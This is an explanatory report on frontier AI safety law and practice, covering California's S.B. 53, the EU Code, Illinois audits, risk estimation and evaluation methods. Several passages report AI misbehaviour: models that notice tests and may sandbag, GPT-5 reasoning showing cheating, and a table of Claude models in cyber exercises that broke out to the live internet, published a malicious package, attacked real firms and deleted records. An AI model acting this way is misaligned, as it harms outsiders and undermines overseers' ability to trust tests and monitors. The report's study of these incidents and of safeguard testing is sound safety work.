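> The head of evaluations will run the 20-task cyber test on a saved copy of the model when total training compute passes 1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and again when reinforcement learning ends. The head of evaluations will send the scores to the chief security officer within three working days. If the model solves eight or more of the 40-hour tasks, the chief security officer will stop training that day and take all saved copies offline. Training will resume only when an outside assessor has confirmed in writing that the company meets RAND Security Level 4.

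On the company's schedule, those tests fall on about 10 April, 20 April, 9 May, 27 June and 14 August 2027. An auditor with the training logs could look for five sets of scores, check the date on each, and know whom to ask if a set were missing.

Writing out the schedule also reveals two gaps of about seven weeks late in the run, because doublings take longer and longer. The company might want another test halfway through reinforcement learning, when it is training the model to carry out tasks. A wider interval would be worse. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment at every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Starting from 10^25 FLOP, a fourfold rule would give the example developer only two tests in the whole run.

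The test also takes a lot of expert time. To know that a task takes a median expert 40 hours, the company has to time some experts doing it. Timing three experts on each of 20 such tasks takes about 2,400 hours of skilled work before the model attempts any of them. This may be one reason companies prefer descriptions to numbers.

California's fines are another reason to write the paragraph above. Stelling, Murray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it remains unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own plan, and including that paragraph makes it fairly clear.

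### Three plans now in force

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two plans, one for the law and one of their own. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for S.B. 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that can go further. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover both California's law and the EU Code, while its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its practices. Having two plans is useful because the company can experiment in the voluntary one without legal risk, but the more ambitious promises may then be the ones the state can't enforce. However, California's ban on materially false statements covers what a company says about managing catastrophic risk in either document.

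Anthropic's voluntary policy is best drafted where it covers the company's own reports. Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, and share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. Anyone can check whether the reports are published on schedule. The policy also creates a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose listed duties include approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model. The commitments on safeguards are weaker, because planned improvements in areas such as security are "not hard commitments" but public goals against which Anthropic will grade itself.

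OpenAI's legal plan has a well-designed threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the middle tier if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because the year is fixed, the threshold doesn't rise as other companies' models improve. The plan is weaker on manipulation. The EU Code requires measurable tiers for this risk, but OpenAI gives none. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The plan also doesn't forecast when a model will reach the next tier, though it is only a public summary of the company's EU framework, and the full version may include a forecast.

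Google recommends a security level for each of its critical thresholds, which is the kind of pairing the EU Code calls for. It recommends "Security level 2+" for models that could substantially help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research, and level 4 for one that could fully automate it. But Google may decide that less security is adequate, for instance if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If every company reasoned like this, the one with the weakest security could set the standard for all of them. Google also doesn't identify the "appropriate governance function" that must find the remaining risk acceptable before release.

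### How researchers have scored the plans

The most thorough grading is by Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management. They scored the twelve plans companies published after the Seoul summit on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published their reasoning for all 780 scores, with quotations from the plans. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian company, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

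They also worked out a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied its competitors' best practice on each criterion.

| Part of the plan | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Comparing each company with the best practices its competitors have committed to is more useful than ranking the companies. A company can object that it's unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of nuclear power, but it can't object that a practice is impossible when a competitor has already committed to it. Companies fall furthest short of their competitors' best practices in governance, where improvement needs no new science. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies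 scored zero on internal audit.

The low scores in risk analysis are harder to fix. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored near zero on committing to look for risks nobody had thought of yet. The study also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing their most important decisions, including whether to pause development.

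The researchers acknowledge that they graded what the plans contained, not what the companies did, and mostly checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also all issued new documents since the study appeared in December 2025, just before S.B. 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which compared companies' plans with the measures in the EU Code, listed plans for only five of eight developers, with none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

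*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that companies' safety plans have mostly not improved as the companies gained experience. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions, and counted a change as material if it altered, for example, the scope, threshold or strength of the obligation. Of the changes he traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. That figure is probably a little high, because Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. An AI system also did the first round of coding, and nobody besides Zhu coded the changes independently. Even so, a large share of the changes would have to be miscoded for the plans to have improved overall.

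### The dispute over duties before training

The main argument against requiring a plan before training is that nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or on which safeguards will then be needed. It has found that lists of controls for future models are too rigid. In 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed often and fixed ones could miss new risks. Google similarly reserves the right to choose specific safeguards when a model reaches a threshold.

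There is a serious objection to one item in S.B. 1047. Before training a model, a developer would have to guess what dangers it would pose in order to describe protections that would satisfy the developer's duty not to produce an unreasonably dangerous model.

Most of the other items don't depend on the model's abilities. Before training anything, a company can decide on its security, its testing dates and who has the power to stop the run, and it can build a shutdown mechanism. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company should specify its safeguards in advance and leave a margin because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly.

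Theft and internal use also make it risky to wait until release. The weights exist from the first day of training and can be stolen before the company releases them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. At that point, OpenAI had to rely on the protections against theft it already had, because safeguards planned for release day would not yet have been in place. S.B. 53 includes both unreleased weights and internal use among its topics.

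In August 2025, METR's template called for strong security before "developing a model that reaches this risk tier", which a company can't apply without knowing how the model will turn out. By November, METR had changed the wording to "Before beginning development". The company still has to guess which tier its model will reach, but now it must do so before it starts, and it could base the guess on the forecasts in the EU Code. The Code is more lenient than the template. It lets a company strengthen its security in stages as the model becomes more capable, and it exempts models that are less capable than one anybody can download. A new model probably qualifies for that exemption early in its training, but a company can't build defenses against state-level hackers in the few weeks before the model becomes too capable to qualify.

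Stopping rules are harder to agree on, and the objection to them is more about competition than prediction. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It still promises to delay in some cases, for instance if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

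The argument has some force for a single company acting alone, but it is much weaker against a law that binds all the main developers, since competitors would have to stop too. A stopping rule is also the one commitment a developer can make without knowing what the model will be able to do. A company that can't say in March which safeguards it will need in July can still promise not to continue without them. The EU Code has such a rule: a signatory may continue development only if it finds the risks acceptable. S.B. 53 has no such rule and ties the review of safeguards to the decision to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, so a developer can finish training first.

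## Assessing a model's risks and recording the evidence

The example developer finishes reinforcement learning on about 14 August 2027 and plans to release its model on 1 October. In those seven weeks, it has to find out how dangerous the finished model is and write up the evidence for regulators in Europe, California and New York. S.B. 53 leaves the method to the company's safety plan. The EU Code, by Samwald and colleagues, sets out a full process that a signatory must complete before release. The company can do much of the early work during training, since only the testing needs the finished model.

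### The EU Code's process

The company starts by listing the risks its model could pose. The list must include the four that the Code names, and the company must look for others under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk, it considers factors such as how fast the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. It also considers the source of the risk, which may be what the model can do, what it tends to do (its "propensities"), or what its surroundings let it do (its "affordances", such as access to the internet). For example, a model that can hack but does so only when asked poses a different risk from one that searches for passwords whenever it gets stuck.

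Next, the company writes scenarios for each risk. The Code lets the company decide how many to write and how detailed to make them, as long as both are appropriate. The example developer might describe a small criminal group with little technical skill using the model to break into a water company's control system and cut off a city's supply. Naming the attacker determines which tests are worth running; an exam on network security, for example, would reveal little about this scenario.

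The company then gathers information that doesn't depend on its model, for example from incident records, research papers, forecasts and expert interviews. In the water scenario, it needs to know how often criminals attempt such attacks and how often they succeed, which it can't learn by testing the model.

The next step is testing, for which the Code requires methods that are at least state of the art, including some open-ended exploration to find unexpected results. Testers may give the model questions or long tasks, act as attackers ("red-teaming"), or run an uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who don't. With any method, they must bring out the model's full abilities ("elicitation"), for example by giving it more computing time, better tools or extra training. Their elicitation must at least match what the attackers in the scenario could manage. Where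 appropriate, they also get a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, because a model may refuse a task that it is able to do.

The company uses this evidence to model the risk, tracing the steps by which the AI model could cause harm, and then estimates how likely and how severe that harm is. Under the Code, the estimate can be a number, a rating such as "moderate", or a grid that sets likelihood against impact.

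Finally, the company compares its estimate with the acceptance criteria in its safety plan, allowing a safety margin. It must judge each risk separately and all of them together. If the result is unacceptable, it must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards, and begin again from the list of risks. Starting from the list makes sense because a safeguard can create a new risk. For instance, if the company gives its strongest hacking tools only to customers it has vetted, criminals have a reason to steal those customers' accounts.

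The Code requires less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process. For a model to qualify, the company must foresee no materially different scenarios, the model must score no higher on relevant light benchmarks, and there must be no known difference that would materially raise the risk. A qualifying model doesn't need outside evaluators or a public summary of its report. This saves work on a smaller version of an existing model, but it relies heavily on the benchmarks being good enough to reveal a difference.

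### Estimating one misuse risk

Suppose criminals attempt 200 attacks a year like the one on the water company, and 0.5% succeed. The example developer's tests and experts suggest that the model's help would raise the success rate to 1.5%.

Without the model: 200 × 0.5% = 1 success a year.

With the model: 200 × 1.5% = 3 successes a year.

The model therefore adds two expected successes a year. If safeguards deny help to 90% of attempts, only 20 get the extra percentage point, and the expected increase falls to 20 × 1% = 0.2. The chance of at least one extra success in a year falls from about 87% to 18%.

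The company still has to estimate severity. An average could mislead, because a regulator would care far more about a rare disaster than about the average severity. Most successful attacks might cut off the water for an hour, but if one in 100 caused a disaster, the safeguarded model would add 0.002 disasters a year, or one every 500 years.

The 1.5% success rate is probably the weakest number in the estimate. An uplift study would need about 1,550 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1.5% success rate from a 0.5% one at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers won't run a study that has 3,100 volunteers attack a water company, so they study easier steps, where more people succeed, and then argue from those steps to the whole attack. That argument depends a lot on judgment, even if the final figure looks precise.

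The 90% is also unreliable because the calculation assumes the safeguards work independently on each attempt, but attackers talk to each other. If one of them publishes a way past the safeguards, every attacker can get the model's help and the expected increase goes back to two. Suppose the company thinks there is a 30% chance that such a method will circulate for the whole year. The expected increase is then 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.74, almost four times the original estimate. The Code requires the Model Report to compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk with the model fully elicited, so a reader should see both ends of the range, 0.2 and 2.

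### What a clean test result can rule out

The example developer also needs evidence that its safeguards are hard to bypass. Suppose its testers make 300 independent tries and none succeeds. If the true chance of a bypass were 1% per try, all 300 would fail about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the chance is below about 1%. When no try succeeds, this upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of tries.

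An attacker can keep trying. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

| Clean tries in testing | 95% upper bound per try | Chance of a bypass in 100 tries, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the testers' attempts resemble the attackers'. Three hundred rewordings of one trick are closer to one attempt than to 300 independent ones, and a determined attacker will look for whatever the testers missed.

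On the other hand, the company can limit the number of tries. If it closes an account after five suspicious requests, and opening another is difficult, an attacker with a 1% chance per try has only about a 5% chance in total. So a test of the model alone can understate how well the whole service would resist an attack. Publishing the weights is also much riskier than selling access, because the company can't limit the tries of someone who has downloaded the model.

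### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms. The writer starts with one overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attaches evidence to each. Measure 7.2 of the EU Code requires something close to a safety case, though the Code doesn't use the term. A signatory must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

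Suppose the example developer's plan sets a limit of 0.5 extra successes a year in the water scenario. The developer's overall claim is that the model stays below this limit when customers use it through the company's own service. That claim depends on three smaller ones.

| Claim | Best estimate | Evidence | Argument fails, other things equal, if the true figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | Incident records, police and insurers | Above 500 |
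| Extra chance of success with the model's help | 1 percentage point | Uplift study, expert judgment | Above 2.5 points |
| Attempts that safeguards deny help | 90% | Red-teaming, monitoring | Below 75% |

The last column contains most of the conditions the company must list under Measure 7.2. It also shows where the argument has room for error, though there is less room than it appears because errors can combine. With 300 attempts, 1.5 extra percentage points and safeguards that stop 80%, the model would add 0.9 successes a year, although any one of those errors alone would leave the total under 0.5.

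The simplest safety case is that the model can't give useful help with causing harm, because then nobody has to trust the safeguards. As models improve, developers can no longer make this argument and must instead show how well their safeguards work, which is harder. Researchers have begun to set out the claims this requires systematically. According to METR's *Notes*, Haskins and colleagues did so in September 2026 for a monitor that blocks an AI agent's dangerous actions. They listed the claims that would need to hold for the monitor to be effective, the evidence for each claim, and the remaining gaps.

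A weakness of safety cases is that a company may write one for the conclusion it already wants, giving evidence for every claim but leaving out the scenario that matters. The format still makes a reviewer's job easier. A reviewer who doubts the 90% figure can challenge it directly, which is much harder with a general assurance that the company has tested its model extensively.

### What the records must contain

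Each legal text asks for a different record of this work.

| | EU Model Report | California transparency report, large developers | S.B. 1047 test records (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Design, training, versions, expected uses, and the principles and instructions it should follow | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions | Not listed |
| Risks | How the company looked for them, its modelling, and its estimates with reasons | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Tests and results from the assessment of critical harm |
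| Test detail | All relevant results, methods, scoring and elicitation, with at least five random samples per test | Not specified | Enough for third parties to replicate the procedure |
| Safeguards | Description, limitations and security measures | Other steps taken under the safety plan | Not listed |
| Reasons for going ahead | Detailed justification and what would undermine it | Not listed | Not listed |
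| Outside evaluators | Their reports where available, or reasons for not using any | Extent of their involvement | Not listed |
| Future changes | Development plans for the next six months | Not listed | Not listed |
| Reader | AI Office, with a public summary if needed for safety | The public | The developer, and its auditor as necessary |
| How long the company keeps it | Supporting documents for at least ten years after release | Unredacted text for five years, if it redacts anything | While the model is available, plus five years |

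The EU report is by far the most detailed, but the public may see little of it. A signatory publishes a summary only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office gets the full report by release day, with redactions only where national security law requires them. If the office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it submits an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. For a release on 1 October, the extended deadline would be 22 October.

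The random-sample rule is useful because it stops a company from choosing only flattering examples, but five samples is a small number. If a model cheats on 10% of its attempts, five random samples will include no cheating 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, but it would need a reason to suspect a problem.

California's report is public and much shorter. Separate summaries on internal use are due every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. According to the text in AGORA, a company that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction.

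Redactions can prevent readers from checking the basis for a report's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The California Legislature chose a practical standard for test records in S.B. 1047: could someone else repeat the test? For the example developer's cyber test, an entry that meets it might read:

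> From 16 to 20 August 2027, we tested the model on 20 cyber tasks, each of which would take a median expert about 40 hours. We used the final saved copy of the model (file number attached), with refusals trained out. It had a command line and a code editor but no internet access. It had one scored attempt at each task, with a limit of 72 hours per attempt. We scored the attempts automatically, then two staff members read every transcript. The model completed 6 of the 20 tasks. Two attempts crashed and we ran them again. The attached folder contains the prompts, code, computing budget and all transcripts, including those from the crashed runs.

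An entry like this takes perhaps an hour to write at the time but could be impossible to reconstruct a year later. The note about crashed runs matters because a company that reruns only its disappointing attempts can raise or lower the score. The company should also record how much the result rules out. A score of six is under its limit of eight, but a model with exactly a 50% chance on each task would score six or lower about 6% of the time.

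S.B. 1047 called only for a procedure that others could repeat, while the EU Code also calls for consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Consistent results are harder to achieve because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a company may need to run each test several times to see how much the score changes.

Anthropic says that by September 2026 its system cards, which can serve as transparency reports in California, had described milder forms of two worrying behaviors, biased reasoning and recklessness. In one business test, for example, Claude Fable 5 called price fixing unethical and then found reasons to do it. The company itself judges how serious such a finding is. Anthropic also says the cards contained no warning of behavior as severe as what had already happened in some of its cybersecurity tests, because its pre-release audits had not detected it.

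California's list would not have exposed this gap. It requires summaries of the assessments a company carried out under its own plan, so a test that nobody thought of would not appear in the report. The EU Code does slightly better by requiring a company to explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model. A short list of what the company did not test would help readers of either document.

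### How assessments go wrong

Weak elicitation is the most common worry. In the record above, the model gets one attempt at each task, but a criminal could let it try many times. If a model solves a task on 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will solve the task at least once in 50 attempts about 92% of the time. A company that reported only the 5% would badly understate what an attacker could do with the model. Software faults and unnoticed refusals also make test results understate what a model can do, so the Code requires companies to give testers the engineering support to find and fix them.

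Tests can overstate abilities too. In March 2026, METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes from recent AI agents that passed a standard automated test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. In a safety assessment, overstating abilities is better than understating them, but a company that raises too many false alarms will find it hard to get anyone to act on a real one.

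A short testing period makes both kinds of error more likely. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. If the example developer begins on Monday 16 August, 20 business days of testing end on 10 September. If the risk turns out to be unacceptable and the company adds safeguards over the weekend, a second round of the same length would end on 8 October, a week after the planned release. The Code doesn't require the company to repeat parts of the assessment that are still appropriate, so managers will be tempted to decide that most of the first round still applies.

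Reading test results may take longer than producing them. In July 2026, Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models might have reached the internet. In August it realized that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and found in them a serious incident from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 by early March, months before it found the incident. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, of which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. That is too many for a team of people to read in a practical amount of time, so developers increasingly rely on one AI model to assess another.

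Tests can also become saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that scores no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. METR measures models by their time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that a model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Within weeks, this shortage of long tasks led to an imprecise result. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. A plan with thresholds at eight and 40 hours could put that model in any of three tiers.

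Better statistics can only help a little. METR (2026) concluded in March that the choice of tasks caused more uncertainty than the choice of method. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for people who had tried the tasks and failed, which raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single model's score, which is a difficulty for safety plans because they set thresholds for single models.

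*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI models as tasks that take 30 minutes. This complicates forecasts because a model's time horizon can rise from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, and the update showed that some abilities are still improving exponentially. If the four-month doubling continues,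 the leading models would pass 100 hours by mid-August 2027, even starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and hacking may not follow exactly the same trend, but the example developer's 40-hour test would probably be too easy for the leading models before the company had finished training. Its own model's score of 6 out of 20 would then look suspiciously low, and the company should check its test setup before treating the result as reassuring.

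Longer tests take more work to prepare. If each task in the company's 20-task test took 100 hours, timing experts on them would take 6,000 hours instead of 2,400, or about three years of one person's work. Tasks that call for judgment may take less time to prepare, but they are harder to score. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of them useful. This result is informative about current models, but it rests on the opinions of a few people and would be hard to turn into a legal threshold.

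For a risk report earlier in 2026, METR (2026) combined several kinds of evidence instead of relying on one score. It used benchmarks, companies' accounts of how they use AI agents internally, eight open-ended challenges (one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure) and "noteworthy absences of evidence". The last means asking what would have happened by now if models had a certain ability, and checking whether it has. This kind of evidence doesn't saturate, but it is of little use for a new model because the public hasn't had a chance to use the model yet.

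Models may also recognize that they are being tested. In November 2026, METR's Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to explore 19 tests of how models behave and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or they spotted a "honeypot", a tempting chance to misbehave that testers had planted. If a model knows it is in a behavior test, its good conduct there is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. A model could also hide an ability by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

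Testers can look for sandbagging, or strategic underperformance, in the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was probably not sandbagging. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading. This evidence helps, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always include everything that influences the model, and an evaluator usually has to take the developer's answers on trust.

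### Tests that harmed outsiders

In 2026, several models made the opposite mistake and treated the real internet as part of a test. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September. All happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model tries to break into a practice computer and retrieve a secret. The same outside partner built all the exercises. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

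| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public store of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
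| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realized that they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after failing to find a way to abort its task |

The open connection doesn't fully explain what happened. At first Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September the company had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the internet was real, and the model's actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company and assumed that the attack was allowed.

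Anthropic's audits before release missed this behavior because the company had never run a cyber exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no solution within the permitted area. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. At that rate, two independent runs would have had a 96% chance of revealing the problem, while more runs of the existing tests would have helped little. The calculation with 300 clean tries has the same weakness, because it applies only to the conditions tested.

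Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions about 30% of the time in similar tests. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement. The models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true.

The problem extended beyond one company and one faulty connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet and it took unauthorized actions there.

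These tests were dangerous partly because they followed good testing practice. To measure what a model can do, evaluators switch off its safeguards, give it tools and tell it to attack a target. They may then leave it to work for a long time. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. A company should therefore assess the risks of such a test before starting it.

The incidents suggest what the assessment should cover. Someone should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment, rather than trusting the partner who built it. The instructions should name the systems that the model may attack, which none of Anthropic's prompts did. The model should have a way to give up. A monitor should be able to block actions as they happen, and it shouldn't rely only on the model's account of its actions. Anthropic's new after-the-fact monitors missed the Mythos 5 case when run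 on the transcripts, because they relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Its new live monitors caught these behaviors reliably.

The law covers little of this. The EU Code requires sandboxes to reduce the risk of a model copying itself out of the company, but it doesn't require a full risk assessment until a model is about to go on the market. The duties that California's two bills attach to release also don't cover evaluation. But S.B. 53 doesn't define internal use, so the example developer could extend its safety plan to its own tests by stating in the plan that they count as internal use.

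## Having outsiders check the plan and the evidence

So far the example developer has written its own plan, run its own tests and judged its own results. Outsiders can check this work by testing the model themselves, by checking whether the company followed its plan (a compliance audit), or by judging whether the plan and safeguards are good enough (an adequacy assessment). The Illinois Act uses "third party" for all three, so a company that reports a third-party review could mean any of them.

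### Passing the audit and failing the assessment

In the water scenario, the example developer's plan allows the model to add up to 0.5 successful attacks a year, and the developer estimates that the model would add 0.2 with safeguards.

An outside tester would try to get the model's help with such an attack and report how often the safeguards failed. A compliance auditor would instead check the company's records to see whether it ran the tests its plan called for on the right dates, and whether it compared its estimate with the limit before going ahead. The company did both, so it would pass the audit.

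An adequacy assessor would ask whether the 0.2 estimate is credible. Allowing for the chance that attackers share a way past the safeguards raises it to 0.74, which is over the limit, so the company would fail the assessment even though it kept every promise in its plan. The assessor might also object to the limit itself. If one successful attack in 100 causes a disaster, a limit of 0.5 a year permits one disaster every 200 years from this scenario alone.

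The auditor did nothing wrong here. If the plan had required the company to allow for shared methods, the audit would have caught the omission. Conversely, a company that forgot the cyber test due on 9 May would have to explain the deviation even if its model were harmless.

### What the current rules ask for

| Law, bill or code | What outsiders must check | How often | Who gets the unredacted result |
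|---|---|---|---|
| S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | Compliance with the developer's duties, including reasonable care | Yearly | Developer, and the Attorney General on request |
| S.B. 53 (in force) | Nothing; the company discloses how it uses outsiders | | |
| EU Code (voluntary) | The model | Before release, with two exceptions | AI Office, where a report is available |
| Illinois S.B. 315 (audits from 2028) | Compliance with the duties on plans and reports | Yearly | Developer |
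| FRONTIER Act, large developers (pending) | Compliance with the safety plan | Yearly | Developer, and probably the Under Secretary of Commerce |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (pending) | Adequacy of the plan, governance and safeguards | At least every six months | Developer and Under Secretary |

The audit in S.B. 1047 was nominally a compliance audit, but it would have gone further than the one in Illinois. The California bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To report on compliance with those duties, an auditor would almost certainly have had to assess the safeguards. The bill also provided for state regulations on how to conduct audits, and for penalties against auditors who broke the rules deliberately or recklessly.

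S.B. 53 requires a large developer to disclose how it uses outsiders, but it does not require an audit. A developer that used no outsiders could probably say so and still comply.

Illinois is so far the only state with an AI law that requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). The bill passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The final text from the Illinois General Assembly requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from January 2028. The audit covers the safety plan, the model reports, the summaries of internal-use risks and the ban on misleading statements. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. In its report, the auditor states whether the company has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's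 internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough power. Assessing these controls requires judgment, but the Act sets no acceptable level of risk, so the auditor has no standard by which to fail a weak plan that the company followed.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a slow audit would delay publication. State officials are entitled only to the redacted version. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from the state's public records law. Legislators therefore seem to have expected officials to obtain some of them, but the Act doesn't explain how.

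For the example developer, the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, three months after it releases its model. Illinois doesn't require a safety plan until that day, so the first audit may not examine whether the developer followed its plan when it decided to release.

A developer may later be able to meet Illinois's requirements by following a federal rule instead. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state would first have to designate the rule, and that the rule's audit requirements must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. This option would matter only if Congress left the state's law in place.

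### Outside testers under the EU Code

The EU Code instead requires a signatory to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to its own staff, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The other is for a signatory that can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. That signatory must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify by how much.

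A company could benefit from the second exception by opening its call late, which is presumably why the Code says "early". The example developer begins testing on Monday 16 August 2027. A call that opened on 19 July would close on Friday 13 August, leaving one weekend to choose evaluators, agree contracts and set up access. The company should open its call in the spring, while the model is still training.

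Evaluators also need the right kind of access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares eight developers with the Code, includes in its list the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Access to that version can greatly change a result. Suppose a model can carry out one step of an attack on 40% of tries when it doesn't refuse, but it refuses 90% of requests. A tester with only the public version would see it succeed about 4% of the time, and couldn't tell a weak model from a strong one that usually refuses.

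The Code also bars a company from storing or analyzing evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise, the company could train its next model on the test questions.

The Code does not clearly require an outside adequacy assessment. A signatory must assure its board, or a similar independent body, that its risk management is adequate, but an internal audit team can provide this assurance, with outside help "as appropriate". The AI Office can still form its own view from the Model Report.

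### The FRONTIER Act's two layers

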